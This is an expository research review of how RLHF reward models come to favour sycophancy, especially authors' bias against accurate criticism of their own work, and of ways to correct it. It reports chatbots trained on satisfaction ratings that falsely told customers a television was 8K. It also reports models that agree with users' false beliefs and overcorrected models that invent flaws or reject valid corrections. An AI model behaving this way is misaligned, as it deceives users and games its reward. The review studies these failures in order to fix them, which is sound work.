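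The raters' choices determine the average gap in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, flattery gets the higher average score exactly when its average log-odds of winning against a critique are above zero. A few almost unanimous rejections of flattery can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it. If raters chose flattery 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, it would win 54% of comparisons and still get a slightly lower average score.

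The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the researchers also tested existing reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had an assistant write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more responses to choose from, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

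This confirms the mechanism for false beliefs but doesn't test criticism of the user's own work. Sharma and colleagues did include feedback on arguments when they studied the training of Claude 2, and found that the model's tendency to give kinder feedback when the user liked a text grew during reinforcement learning. But using the same reward model to choose the best of several responses reduced some other kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

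A similar bias can arise when AI systems do the judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small language model with AI judges that scored responses for one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, and trained comparison copies with judges that favoured the opposite of each value. The judges' instructions never mentioned flattery, but the supportiveness judges were told to penalise responses that "challenge the user's position". After 10 training steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the comparison models. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000.

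The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 randomly selected values had effects in both directions. Even explicit instructions against flattery may not be enough to prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI model chose between responses using a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, and a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

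## Training critics on results instead of ratings

A developer can also reward a critic for the results of its critiques instead of authors' ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, argues that ratings collected within a single session favour agreement and face-saving language, even when discomfort would serve the user better in the long run. Such ratings also come too early to reflect results. The short story writer clicks thumbs down before revising the story, sending it to a magazine or hearing from any readers.

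### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots that advise customers. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated result of following the advice before rating the advice.

The method depends on distinguishing two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, s the state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit the user can expect from acting on z in that world.

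foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that the user believes in

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s in a separate model of the world

The user's beliefs matter in both cases because they affect what the user does. In the foresight value, they also affect what the user expects to get, and a chatbot can raise that expectation with a false statement. The world model can be a language model without access to the conversation. Its predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them more optimistic through what it tells the user.

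Suppose a chatbot tells a customer who needs an 8K television that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the customer leaves a high rating. The television is actually 4K, so the hindsight value is −1.

### A shopping adviser trained on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to simulate customers who each needed a product with a particular feature. Each customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and had three products to choose from, but only the chatbots could see the full list of features. The customer then decided what to buy, if anything, and picked the store with the better service. They trained chatbots on 10,000 of these choices between stores. In the hindsight version, the customer picked a store only after learning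 whether the purchase had the required feature.

The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
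| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their true utility fell. Their utility averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, this chatbot said that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product information didn't specify the resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that had 8K resolution.

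The figures for people come from an experiment with 200 participants, who used chatbots based on a different model. Before participants learned whether their product met the requirement, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer looking only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The difference appeared after they found out, when they chose whether to return the product. The regret rate is based on those choices. The purchases were imaginary, so real buyers might react more strongly.

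Liang and colleagues compared the simulated judge with people in ten scenarios, and it chose the same store as the majority of 30 people every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it always agrees with the majority, because a judge that agreed only three quarters of the time would still match in all ten about one time in 18.

Hindsight helps only if the result reveals the problem. One chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got the racks and never learned about the cheaper machine.

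### From advice to critique

The customers hadn't made the televisions, and they rated misleading advice highly because they believed it, so the study can't show that hindsight reduces an author penalty. It does suggest that later ratings can correct for false hopes. If an assistant praises a flawed ending, the writer may expect a magazine to accept the story. A rating given after the magazine replies would no longer reflect that expectation.

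However, the writer's pride may still affect the later rating. A writer whose story is rejected can blame the editor's taste and still resent the critic who warned about the letter. The rejection is also a new verdict on the story, which could itself bias the rating. Showing the result to a neutral rater would be safer. Telling writers in advance that they will see a result might also help, since the students in Batmanov and Grigoryeva's study gave bad news more weight when they expected to learn their true rank.

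Some recent methods learn from later signals that are still the user's own reactions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learns from the user's next message, which may point out that the last answer ignored an instruction. This makes sense when someone asked for YES or NO and got a paragraph. But if a model correctly criticises a story's ending as unclear and the writer replies that it is perfectly clear, the same method could teach the model that its criticism was a mistake. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes two systems, RbtAct and GoodPoint, that learn to review papers from authors' responses to earlier reviews. Authors often know when a reviewer has misread them, but their responses can also be defensive.

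### Critics rewarded for better revisions

Researchers can avoid the author's reaction altogether if a model revises the work and a test checks the revision. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for computer programs with a method called CTRL:

1. A model called the generator writes a program for a problem that comes with a set of tests.
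2. The critic writes several critiques of the program. Each contains an analysis, suggested changes and a verdict on whether the program is correct.
3. The generator revises the program separately for each critique.
4. A computer runs the tests on each revision. The critique earns 1 if the revision passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes a critique more likely if it earned more than the average for that program, and less likely if it earned less.

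The size of the adjustment depends on the critique's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four critiques leads to a working program, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

Only the generator has to read the critique, and nobody has to like it. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, 7.88% of the generator's first attempts passed. Revising with an untrained critic raised this to 8.36%, and with the trained critic to 11.76%, or 16.24% after five rounds. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator it hadn't trained with, raising its success rate from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds.

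This reward discourages false accusations, at least when the generator acts on them, whereas a count of planted errors does not. Following the untrained critic's advice broke about 23% of the correct programs, compared with 11% for the trained critic. For scientific problems, *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward when a wrong solution becomes right after critique, and the largest penalty when a right one becomes wrong.

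Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained critics of mathematical solutions with a combined reward:

reward = J + λR

J is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the solution is right, and 0 otherwise. R is the share of eight revisions that reach the correct answer. R counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic said so, and λ sets its weight. Using several revisions makes the reward less dependent on luck, and *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also recommends it.

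Tang and colleagues added R because accurate verdicts alone hadn't helped much. When they trained a critic to imitate good examples, it judged 80.6% of solutions to a 2025 mathematics competition correctly, up from 51.8%. But revising with its advice raised the share of correct solutions only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning with both rewards raised that share to 21.2%. Training the critic further on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement didn't require rewarding revisions.

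### Better revisions without an answer key

A short story has no unit tests. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore had a judge model compare revisions with the originals, in tasks that included dialogue and summarisation as well as mathematics and code. For each critique, another model wrote five revisions:

critique utility = (revisions preferred to the original + half the ties) / number of revisions

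Three wins, one tie and one loss give a utility of 0.7. The judge compared each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever text came first. This method still depends on an opinion, but the opinion is about the revised text and comes from a judge that didn't write it.

The researchers also trained critics the usual way, on the judge's preferences between critiques. All five critic models scored higher on critique utility when trained on revisions, by 4.6 to 11.4 percentage points. This comparison favours revision training, which optimised the same measure, but the advantage also appeared on problems with known answers. With critiques from one of the models, 71% of solutions to a set of school mathematics problems were correct when that model was trained on revisions, compared with 61% when it was trained on preferences.

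People then compared critiques of 200 responses and the revisions that resulted. The table shows how often they preferred the critic trained on revisions, minus how often they preferred its rival, in percentage points.

| Rival critic | Lead in critiques | Lead in revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, untrained | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Same model, trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
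| Much larger model, untrained | 50.5 | 19.5 |

People liked some of the three rivals' critiques much more than others, but the revisions based on them were about equally far behind. The raters were judging criticism of a chatbot's answers, so their own pride wasn't at stake. Even neutral ratings can therefore be a poor guide to which critique will help.

*FeedEval* (2026) found something similar for essays. The researchers trained one model on feedback GPT-5.1 had selected as high-quality and another on feedback it had selected as low-quality. Essays revised with the first model's feedback did not consistently improve more than those revised with the second's.

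### When the author does the revising

In these experiments, the reviser was a language model with no reason to take offence. A human author who feels insulted by a sound critique may leave the story unchanged. The critique then gets no reward, so ego threat can lower a critique's reward even if the author never rates it.

The following example uses invented numbers. Fixing the letter would improve the story by 2 points, but the writer resents the criticism and has only a 20% chance of acting on it. Trimming a few sentences would add half a point, and the writer is happy to do it.

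| Critique | Gain if followed | Chance the writer follows it | Average gain with the writer | Gain with a neutral reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ending depends on an impossible letter | 2.0 | 20% | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| A few sentences need trimming | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.5 |

A critic trained on this writer's revisions would learn to suggest the trimming. That is still better than learning to flatter, since praise that leads to no revision gets no reward. The critic could also learn to be tactful. If a kinder wording raised the chance of fixing the letter from 20% to 30%, the average gain would be 0.60, and the critic would learn to make the more important criticism instead.

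The bias may be smaller in revisions than in ratings. In the cover-letter experiment, writers with low scores revised more than those with high scores, and most authors in Leblanc and Picek's study used advice from a reviewer that many of them distrusted. But a missing revision doesn't show whether the author felt threatened by the critique, was busy, didn't understand it or knew it was wrong.

If a neutral person, or a model that always tries to follow the critique, revised the story, the author's pride would not affect the result. The reward would then measure how much the critique helps a willing reviser rather than how much it helps the author. This reward would give the critic little reason to be polite, since a contemptuous critique could score as high as a considerate one. A neutral reviser could also spoil what the author was trying to do and still produce a story that a judge prefers.

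*Closing the Loop* (2024) tries a compromise. One language model learns from real students' revisions to imitate how students use feedback, and another learns to write feedback that leads to better simulated revisions. However, if the real students tended to ignore unwelcome criticism, the first model could learn to ignore it too.

### Whether the critique deserves the credit

Even with a willing reviser, a better text doesn't prove that the critique was useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, by keeping the drafts and the revising model the same and changing only the feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33.

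| Feedback given to the reviser | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the right critique would have happened without any feedback, so a critic rewarded for the total improvement would get credit for the reviser's own work. Subtracting the improvement made without a critique gives a fairer estimate of the critique's effect. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents by also letting them try again without a critique.

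The reviser's ability matters too. When Kim and colleagues gave the same critiques to larger models, the revisions followed the advice more closely and improved more. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated higher, but the resulting revisions were barely better on average. The critic was also most useful to the model it had trained with. When the writing model later learned from its revised texts, its score rose by 3.63 points with a critic trained for that model and by 2.29 with one trained for a much smaller model. A critic trained with a model as its reviser may therefore be poorly suited to human novelists, who get tired.

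Kim and colleagues propose a reward called TAISCORE, which is meant to credit a critique only for improvements it caused. A judge model reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that weakness improved and whether the text still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is used as the critic's reward. The critiques in the last row of the table came from a critic trained this way. A critic rewarded only for better revisions produced an improvement of 2.11, and one rewarded only for critiques that looked good produced 1.90.

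Language models gave all of these scores, but people agreed with the main result. For 50 writing tasks, three students compared texts by models that had learned from revisions made with different critics. At least two of the three students preferred the text from the TAISCORE group in 35 cases and the text from the group with a much larger, untrained critic in seven.

With human authors, the overall score would have the same weakness as other revision rewards, because it partly depends on whether the author followed the advice. The separate scores could still be useful, because they would distinguish a valid critique that the author didn't follow from an invalid one. A researcher could then ask why the author rejected the valid critique.

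### Results that are unclear, slow or show up elsewhere

For a short story, somebody has to decide whether the revision is better. A judge who doesn't know which version is the revision, or what the critic said, has less reason to favour either. But judges can still prefer longer or more conventional prose, and a critic trained on their choices would learn to recommend it.

Some researchers return to rating the feedback itself. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to match human judgements of whether feedback is good teaching, including whether it identifies the story's main problem and offers suitable encouragement. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses several criteria to reward feedback on essays, because no single yes-or-no test can establish its quality. If someone other than the writer judges the feedback, the writer's pride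 doesn't affect these rewards, but they don't show whether the feedback led to better writing.

Other results are clear but take a long time to arrive. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measures of people's long-term use of AI into rewards or limits for training. For critiques of stories, this would require a large sample. If magazines accept 10% of stories revised with one critic's help and 12% of those revised with another's, a researcher would need about 3,800 stories per critic for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The replies might take months, and the developer may have replaced both critics by then.

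*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried collecting real hindsight. Eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with chatbots, then asked again when a related email appeared. In two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 had both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The email also showed only that the topic had come up again, not that the person had followed the advice.

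Simulation is faster, and even rough simulations may help. When Liang and colleagues had the small chatbot model simulate results itself, its customers' true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the large model simulated them and −0.71 without hindsight. But checking a television's resolution is much easier than predicting what an editor will think of a story. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation.

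A critique can also improve a writer's next piece without improving the current one. The writer might abandon the story about the letter and plan the next plot more carefully. A reward based on revisions would score that critique as a failure. It would also give a high score to a critic that rewrote the ending, even if the writer learned nothing. Tang and colleagues faced a related problem in mathematics, and filtered the critic's early training data to remove examples that risked giving away the solution.

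To reward lasting improvement, a developer would have to compare the next stories that authors write without the critic's help, much as researchers judged calculus teachers by grades in later courses. The developer would also have to assign critics to authors at random and keep track of authors who stopped writing. Without that tracking, a critic that drove away the weaker authors would seem to have improved the rest.

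## A study design and correction for reward-model data

Results take time and may have causes other than the critique, so developers will probably keep using ratings. To correct the ratings, developers need to know how large the author penalty is and how much of it arises because authors know their own work best. The study below could estimate both. Its participants and numbers are invented for illustration.

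### Four hundred short stories

Suppose 400 people each submit a story to a workshop that offers no prizes. Each story receives four short critiques. Two editors check every statement in the critiques against the story.

| | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Notes a repeated phrase and praises a clue that foreshadows the ending | Notes a repeated phrase and praises a clue that isn't in the story |
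| Harsh | Points out that the ending depends on a letter nobody could have sent | Complains that the story never explains why the narrator left home, although page three does |

The serious flaws have to be the author's own, because an inserted flaw wouldn't threaten the author's ego. The false objections can imitate mistakes that reviewers make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sorts comments by expert scientists on AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. In 37 comments, the experts found that the AI had called something missing when the paper explicitly stated it. In six, they found that it had misread a figure or caption, and in five, that it had misquoted the paper or made up a quotation. False claims that something is missing suit this study well, since anyone can check them against the paper.

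The researchers write a random half of the critiques bluntly and the other half politely. This lets them test whether bluntness bothers authors more than other people.

Each critique is rated by the story's author and by two other writers from the workshop, who have read the story and act as neutral raters. Every writer also rates the critiques of two other people's stories, so the same people serve in both roles, and a difference between authors' and neutral raters' ratings can't come from different habits in using the scale.

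Everyone separately rates each critique's truth, usefulness and tone from 1 to 7. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Separate questions don't remove the bias, as the NeurIPS authors showed, but they let a developer treat each answer differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend checking whether people answer consistently. That would catch careless raters but not an author who consistently resents criticism.

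The researchers randomly divide the stories in two further ways. All three raters see the critic's overall score for half the stories, but not for the other half. The score is 2 out of 5 for harsh critiques and 4 out of 5 for mild ones. Independently, half the authors rate the critiques immediately and half after revising their stories. When the author revises first, the neutral raters also try to revise a passage before rating. Before reading any critique, all three raters say how good they think the story is.

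### The regression

The following equation describes each rating:

y = α + γQ + ηH + ρA + π(A × H) + u + e

Q is critique quality. For the truth ratings, it is 1 if the critique is accurate and 0 if it is false. H is 1 if the critique is harsh, and A is 1 if the rater is the author. The term u is the rater's general leniency, and e is whatever is specific to that one rating.

The coefficient η measures how much lower neutral raters score harsh critiques than mild ones, and ρ measures how authors' ratings of mild critiques differ from neutral raters' ratings. The author penalty is −π, because A × H equals 1 only when an author rates a harsh critique.

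Suppose the average truth ratings are as follows.

| | Authors | Neutral raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, accurate | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Harsh, accurate | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Mild, false | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Harsh, false | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Authors give mild critiques 4.5 on average and harsh ones 3.1, a gap of 1.4. Neutral raters give mild critiques 4.5 and harsh ones 4.3, a gap of 0.2. The regression estimates are therefore −0.2 for η, zero for ρ and −1.2 for π, which is an author penalty of 1.2 points.

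Adding the terms Q × A, Q × H and Q × A × H gives a separate penalty for each kind of critique. The penalty is (5.8 − 4.6) − (5.6 − 5.4) = 1.0 for accurate critiques and (3.2 − 1.6) − (3.4 − 3.2) = 1.4 for false ones. If other factors make individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the accurate-critique penalty runs from about 0.75 to 1.25.

Authors in this example are biased, but they are better than neutral raters at recognising false objections. They rate accurate harsh critiques 3.0 points above false ones, compared with 2.2 points for neutral raters. They also rate accurate harsh critiques above false praise, so an AI critic trained on their truth ratings wouldn't learn to invent compliments. It would learn to stick to small points, because mild accurate critiques score highest.

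### Separating pride from knowledge

The penalty of 1.0 for accurate critiques is the best evidence against explaining the ratings by authors' better knowledge of the story, since knowing a story well is no reason to call a true statement about it false. This argument applies only to the truth ratings, because an author who plans to cut the last chapter can reasonably call an accurate remark about it useless.

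Authors rate false objections 1.6 points lower than neutral raters do, but false praise only 0.2 points lower. They know what is in the story in both cases, so knowledge alone can't explain why the gap is larger for objections.

Suppose the penalty for accurate critiques is 1.3 when raters see the critic's score and 0.7 when they don't. Authors in the two groups know their stories equally well, so knowledge can't explain the difference of 0.6, though honest overconfidence still could. The comparison is also less precise because each group has only 200 stories, so the study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more.

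To account for overconfidence, the researchers compare authors with neutral raters who thought as highly of the story. If the penalty falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the lower figure is a cautious estimate of self-protection. A developer correcting truth ratings should still use 1.0, because an accurate critique is equally true whether the story's author underrates it out of overconfidence or hurt.

The overall penalty of 1.2 mixes the effects of pride and knowledge, because half the critiques behind it are false and authors have good reason to reject those. Comparing ratings before and after revision doesn't separate the two effects either, because a smaller penalty afterwards could mean that authors have calmed down or that they have discovered the advice works.

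Asking authors for their reasons probably wouldn't separate ego threat from accuracy judgements. Yang and colleagues asked the cover-letter writers why they had or hadn't revised, and classed 13 answers as mainly about emotions and five as mainly about tone. People may not notice that their pride is hurt, or may not want to admit it.

### How close published studies come

None of the four closest studies used the full procedure on critiques. Yang and colleagues assigned scores at random, but all the critiques were harsh and no outsiders rated them.

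Goldberg and colleagues had authors and outsiders rate the same NeurIPS reviews, but did not randomize the verdicts or plant false objections. ALMA hid the verdict only from outsiders. Naveed and Fain measured how people revised their emails after feedback, but reported no approval ratings for that feedback.

The parts of the design are therefore familiar, and only their combination would be new. Checking would probably be the most expensive part, because editors have to find in each story a serious flaw that any careful reader would accept as real.

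### Accuracy labels from neutral raters only

The researchers can't subtract a penalty of 1.0 on a seven-point scale directly from a reward model's scores, because those scores are in log-odds. They would also need to ask authors and neutral raters to choose between pairs of responses, then fit the same kind of equation to those choices.

Suppose this gives the figures from the earlier example, in which neutral raters score an honest critique 0.5 points above a flattering reply and authors score the critique 1.5 points lower than neutral raters do. If authors supply 80% of the labels, an uncorrected reward model scores the critique 0.67 points below the flattering reply.

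The simplest correction is to train an accuracy score on the neutral raters' labels alone, which restores the critique's lead of 0.5. Authors' labels are then used to train separate scores for usefulness and tone, because authors know what they plan to do with the story and how the critique made them feel. Outsiders may judge those feelings poorly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions people reported in their own posts with the emotions outsiders saw in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

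However, the developer still has to combine the scores. If a critique scores 0.5 higher than flattery on accuracy but 1.0 lower in the authors' scores, it ranks higher overall only if accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight. It would be safer to use the tone score only for choosing between different wordings of the same criticism.

Keeping the scores separate at least makes such a problem visible. *From Constitutions to Control* makes this argument for reward models built from named behaviours, where a developer can find the weight on sycophancy and change it. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could never receive a positive weight, and the overall results were similar.

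Neutral raters also have drawbacks. They rate longer critiques higher, and in the invented data they were worse than authors at spotting false objections. A developer who discards the authors' truth labels loses their better judgement on this.

### Subtracting the penalty

A developer can keep all the labels by including the penalty in the formula for authors' choices:

P(author prefers critique) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1.5)))

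Here d is the critique's true lead. Authors choose the critique 27% of the time, or −1.0 in log-odds. Adding back 1.5 gives d = 0.5, the same lead that the neutral raters' labels give.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) developed a general form of this correction. Their method estimates how much each rater favours responses with a named attribute, such as length, and does so during training, together with the quality of the responses. They tested it with direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model, but say that the same correction also works in reward models.

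Ferrara and colleagues also prove that choices reveal how biased raters are relative to one another, but not how biased they are on average. If every rater is an author, a choice rate of 27% fits a good critique with a penalty of 1.5 just as well as a bad critique with no penalty. They suggest estimating the general level of bias from a few people known to be unbiased. In this study, those people would be the neutral raters.

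In one test, they added signatures to responses and simulated raters who preferred names associated with a particular gender or race. Ordinary training raised the share of favoured names from about half to at least 96%. The correction removed 81–95% of that shift. With real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers, the correction removed about half of the length that training added. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing all the added length might have been a mistake.

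For critiques, the attribute might be "names a serious flaw in the user's work". The developer would need a reliable way to recognise it, because the method corrects only for attributes it is given. The result also depends on the size of the penalty. With authors supplying 80% of the labels, subtracting 1.0 instead of 1.5 would leave the critique only 0.12 points ahead, while subtracting 2.0 would put it 0.89 ahead. The ordering-based method designed for student ratings doesn't require the developer to specify a penalty size, but it needs finely graded verdicts.

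*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a different subtraction, which lowers the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief by the smallest amount that stops training from making the assistant more sycophantic. In the example with two replies, the flattering one loses 0.67 points, so that it ties with the critique. The assistant would then flatter as often as it did before training, whereas correcting for the author penalty would make it flatter less.

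### Telling the reward model who rated

A developer can give the reward model the rater's role as an extra input instead of using a fixed penalty. During training, the model learns to predict a 27% chance that an author will choose the critique and a 62% chance that a neutral rater will. The developer then sets the role to neutral whenever the model scores responses.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes the general idea as predicting a rating from the item and information about the rater. That information can be demographics, a few of the rater's earlier ratings, or a written description of their values. Leaving it out amounts to averaging over all raters.

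This approach allows the penalty to vary with the text. Authors may resent criticism of a poem about a dead parent more than criticism of a complaint about headphones, and the model can learn the difference from examples. But the training data must include neutral ratings of critiques of both kinds of text. If neutral raters have judged only critiques of emails, the model has to extrapolate from those ratings to critiques of poems.

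Setting the role to neutral may leave much of the bias in place if the reward model has learned to reward praise after the words "I wrote this". To prevent this, neutral raters should judge the same conversations authors judged, with those words included.

Role is only one fact about a rater, and some researchers have tried to model every person separately. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to train a separate model for each rater. The method worked on artificial data, but its developers never showed that it worked on larger problems.

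### A small set with known answers

A company may have thousands of authors' choices and only a few hundred critiques that experts have checked. Statisticians can combine the two by measuring the authors' bias on the checked items:

corrected rate = checked rate + λ × (authors' rate elsewhere − authors' rate on checked items)

Suppose experts check 500 pairs and find the critique better in 60% of them. Authors chose the critique in 28% of those pairs and in 30% of another 9,500 pairs. With λ at 1, the corrected rate is 60 + (30 − 28) = 62%.

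The authors' labels may add little. Suppose the authors choose the critique in 40% of the pairs where it is better and 10% of those where it is worse. The 500 checked answers alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The correction with λ at 1 would raise the standard error to 2.5 points, because it adds noise from the authors' labels. With the best λ, about a third, it would be 2.1 points. The 9,500 author labels would then improve the estimate about as much as 55 more checked answers.

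A reward model may benefit more, because it has to learn about many kinds of text, not a single average. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a few human labels and many cheap ones, with a method that adjusts the balance between the two during training. In the hardest test, 1% of the labels came from people, and they flipped 20% of the rest at random. Their model chose the response people preferred 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier correction method and 64% for a model trained on the human labels alone.

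Random flips are easier to overcome than authors' bias because they don't all favour the same kind of response. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used labels from smaller reward models with systematic preferences for certain styles. When those labels matched people's choices 66% of the time, the new method reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% using human labels alone. It still reached 71% when the models' labels were no better than chance. Such labels contain almost no information about people's preferences, so part of the improvement may come from something else in the training.

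The method also keeps some of the bias on purpose, because accepting a small bias can be worthwhile if it greatly reduces random error. If the correction from trusted labels has weight a, then 1 − a of the bias remains in each training step, so a weight of 0.7 would leave 30% of the authors' bias in place. The method raises the weight when it detects a large bias or has more trusted labels.

The checked critiques should also resemble those the assistant will write. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting preference data by whether the user's claims are valid, which would help keep unusual cases from dominating the correction.

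None of these teams tested their corrections on choices people made about critiques of their own work. Frankel and colleagues replaced labels with random or model-generated ones, and Ferrara and colleagues studied names, length and formatting.

### Rewarding harshness

If a developer overcorrects for ego threat, the reward model will favour objections that authors were right to reject. Suppose authors choose a false objection over a neutral reply only 10% of the time, a log-odds of −2.2. Adding back the estimated penalty of 1.5 raises this to −0.7, so the neutral reply still scores higher. Adding back 2.5 raises it to 0.3, so the false objection scores higher and the assistant will learn to make up serious flaws.

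Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tested R-DPO, an existing method for reducing the preference for long answers. It removed 77–89% of the length that ordinary training had added, more than their own method did. But on pairs that differed in length, the resulting model favoured shorter answers more than the raters did.

Before using a corrected reward model, the developer can check that it scores each planted false objection below a reply that raises no objection, and that it still scores accurate harsh critiques above flattery. If no single penalty passes both tests, the correction needs to take into account more than how harsh the critique is.

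### Authors who are right

An author who disputes a critique may have noticed a mistake in it. A developer who treats every complaint as wounded pride could train an assistant that refuses to admit errors. Attempts to reduce sycophancy have had a similar effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports tests in which a user correctly contradicted a model's wrong answer. Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted only 27–47% of these corrections, while models trained with the researchers' method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65–80%.

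*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds the same pattern across models. Those that gave in to wrong suggestions less often also tended to accept fewer correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), several training methods improved either resistance to wrong suggestions or acceptance of correct ones at the expense of the other, often even when the researchers optimised for both.

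The trade-off between correcting mistakes and resisting wrong suggestions may be avoidable. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), it appears when a model can't finish its reasoning. With room for a full reply, models could do both, and pushback led to more good corrections than bad ones. The experiments all used questions with correct answers, and disputes about a story's ending may be harder.

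The developer can ask authors who reject a criticism to point to the passage that refutes it. A neutral rater checks that passage and relabels the critique if the author is right. In the invented study, this would catch the false objection about why the narrator left home, because the author could point to page three. Authors who are merely offended would have nothing to point to. But the procedure won't settle disagreements about taste, and it misses authors who are right but don't reply.

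### Penalties that vary between people

When the average penalty is 1.0, some authors may have a penalty of 3.0 and others none. Estimating each author's penalty separately isn't practical at first, because four critiques of one story provide little information about a person. In the invented study, such an estimate would have a standard error of 2.6 points.

Statisticians usually handle this by moving each person's estimate towards the average, with more movement for less reliable estimates. The weight on the person's own data is:

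weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true penalties between people, and V is the error variance of the estimate for this person. Suppose true penalties have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the penalty estimated from one author's ratings is 3.0. After one story, the weight is 0.09 and the best estimate is 1.2. If the same pattern held over ten stories, the weight would be about 0.5 and the best estimate would be 2.0.

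*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used this approach to predict how 1,394 people would rate responses on a 100-point scale. It estimated how generously each person rated and how strongly their ratings followed the reward model's scores. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Estimating each person separately, without moving the estimates towards the average, was already enough to reduce it to 23.7.

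That correction alone would not solve the problem of flattery. Stretching or shifting a person's scale makes the numbers fit better but leaves the order of the responses unchanged, and Raj's method chose the preferred response exactly as often as before. A correction for the author penalty has to change the order, so the developer would need to apply the same approach to the extra amount each author subtracts from harsh critiques.

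A company that estimated each user's bias would hold a record of how badly each user takes criticism. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as personal data.

### Users who never rate

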